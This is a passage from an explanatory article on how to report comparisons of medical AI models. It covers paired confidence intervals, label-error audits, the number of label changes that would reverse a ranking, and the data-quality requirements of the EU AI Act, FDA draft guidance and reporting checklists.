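A paired interval shows the uncertainty in the gap between two models tested on the same patients. If b patients favour one model, c favour the other and there are N in all, the approximate 95% interval is:

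(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

In the example, A leads by 2.0 points before the review, with an interval from just above 0 to 4.0. Treating the two scores as if they came from different patients would widen the interval to −1.1 to 5.1. After the physicians correct the discordant labels, B leads by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.8. The review therefore removes the evidence that A is better, but does not establish that B is.

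A significance test should count patients rather than judges' votes. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 answer pairs and had ten model judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the samples for one type of task, the result was statistically significant when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent but not when each pair was counted once.

An evaluation can easily include the number of label changes that would reverse the models' order. Reversing A's original lead of 20 patients would take 11 changes on discordant items, and reversing B's lead of 8 after label correction would take 5. Readers can compare these numbers with the audited error rate, ideally the rate among discordant items.

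That error rate should be reported with its own interval and a description of how the auditors chose the items. For example, *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers* reports that a physician rejected 40 of 200 labels assigned by software, or 20.0%, with an interval of 15.0% to 26.1%. The paper also states that its model scores measure agreement with the software's rules, not with expert judgement.

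The report should also name the exact version of the test set. For the hospital in the example, all this fits in a few lines:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 patients, version and date of labels stated |
| Original labels | A leads by 2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0); 11 label changes would reverse the order |
| After review of all 100 discordant items | B leads by 0.8 points (−1.2 to 2.8); 5 label changes would reverse the order |
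| Separate random audit of 100 patients | 7 wrong labels, or 7% (3% to 14%) |

### What laws and guidelines require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires suitable labelling and cleaning practices. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028. The duty applies to the company that supplies the system, so it doesn't cover an independent public leaderboard.

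The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, which is not binding, asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the labels, the manufacturer should describe their qualifications, how it combined their opinions and how much those opinions varied.

Guidelines for journal articles list similar details to report. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers the source of the labels, the annotators' qualifications and the variation between annotators. TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, covers who judged subjective outcomes and whether they did so blind. STARD, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the result of the test under study.

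None of these documents sets a maximum label error rate or addresses how many label changes would reverse a comparison. A study can describe its annotators fully, as the guidelines recommend, without anyone rechecking a label.
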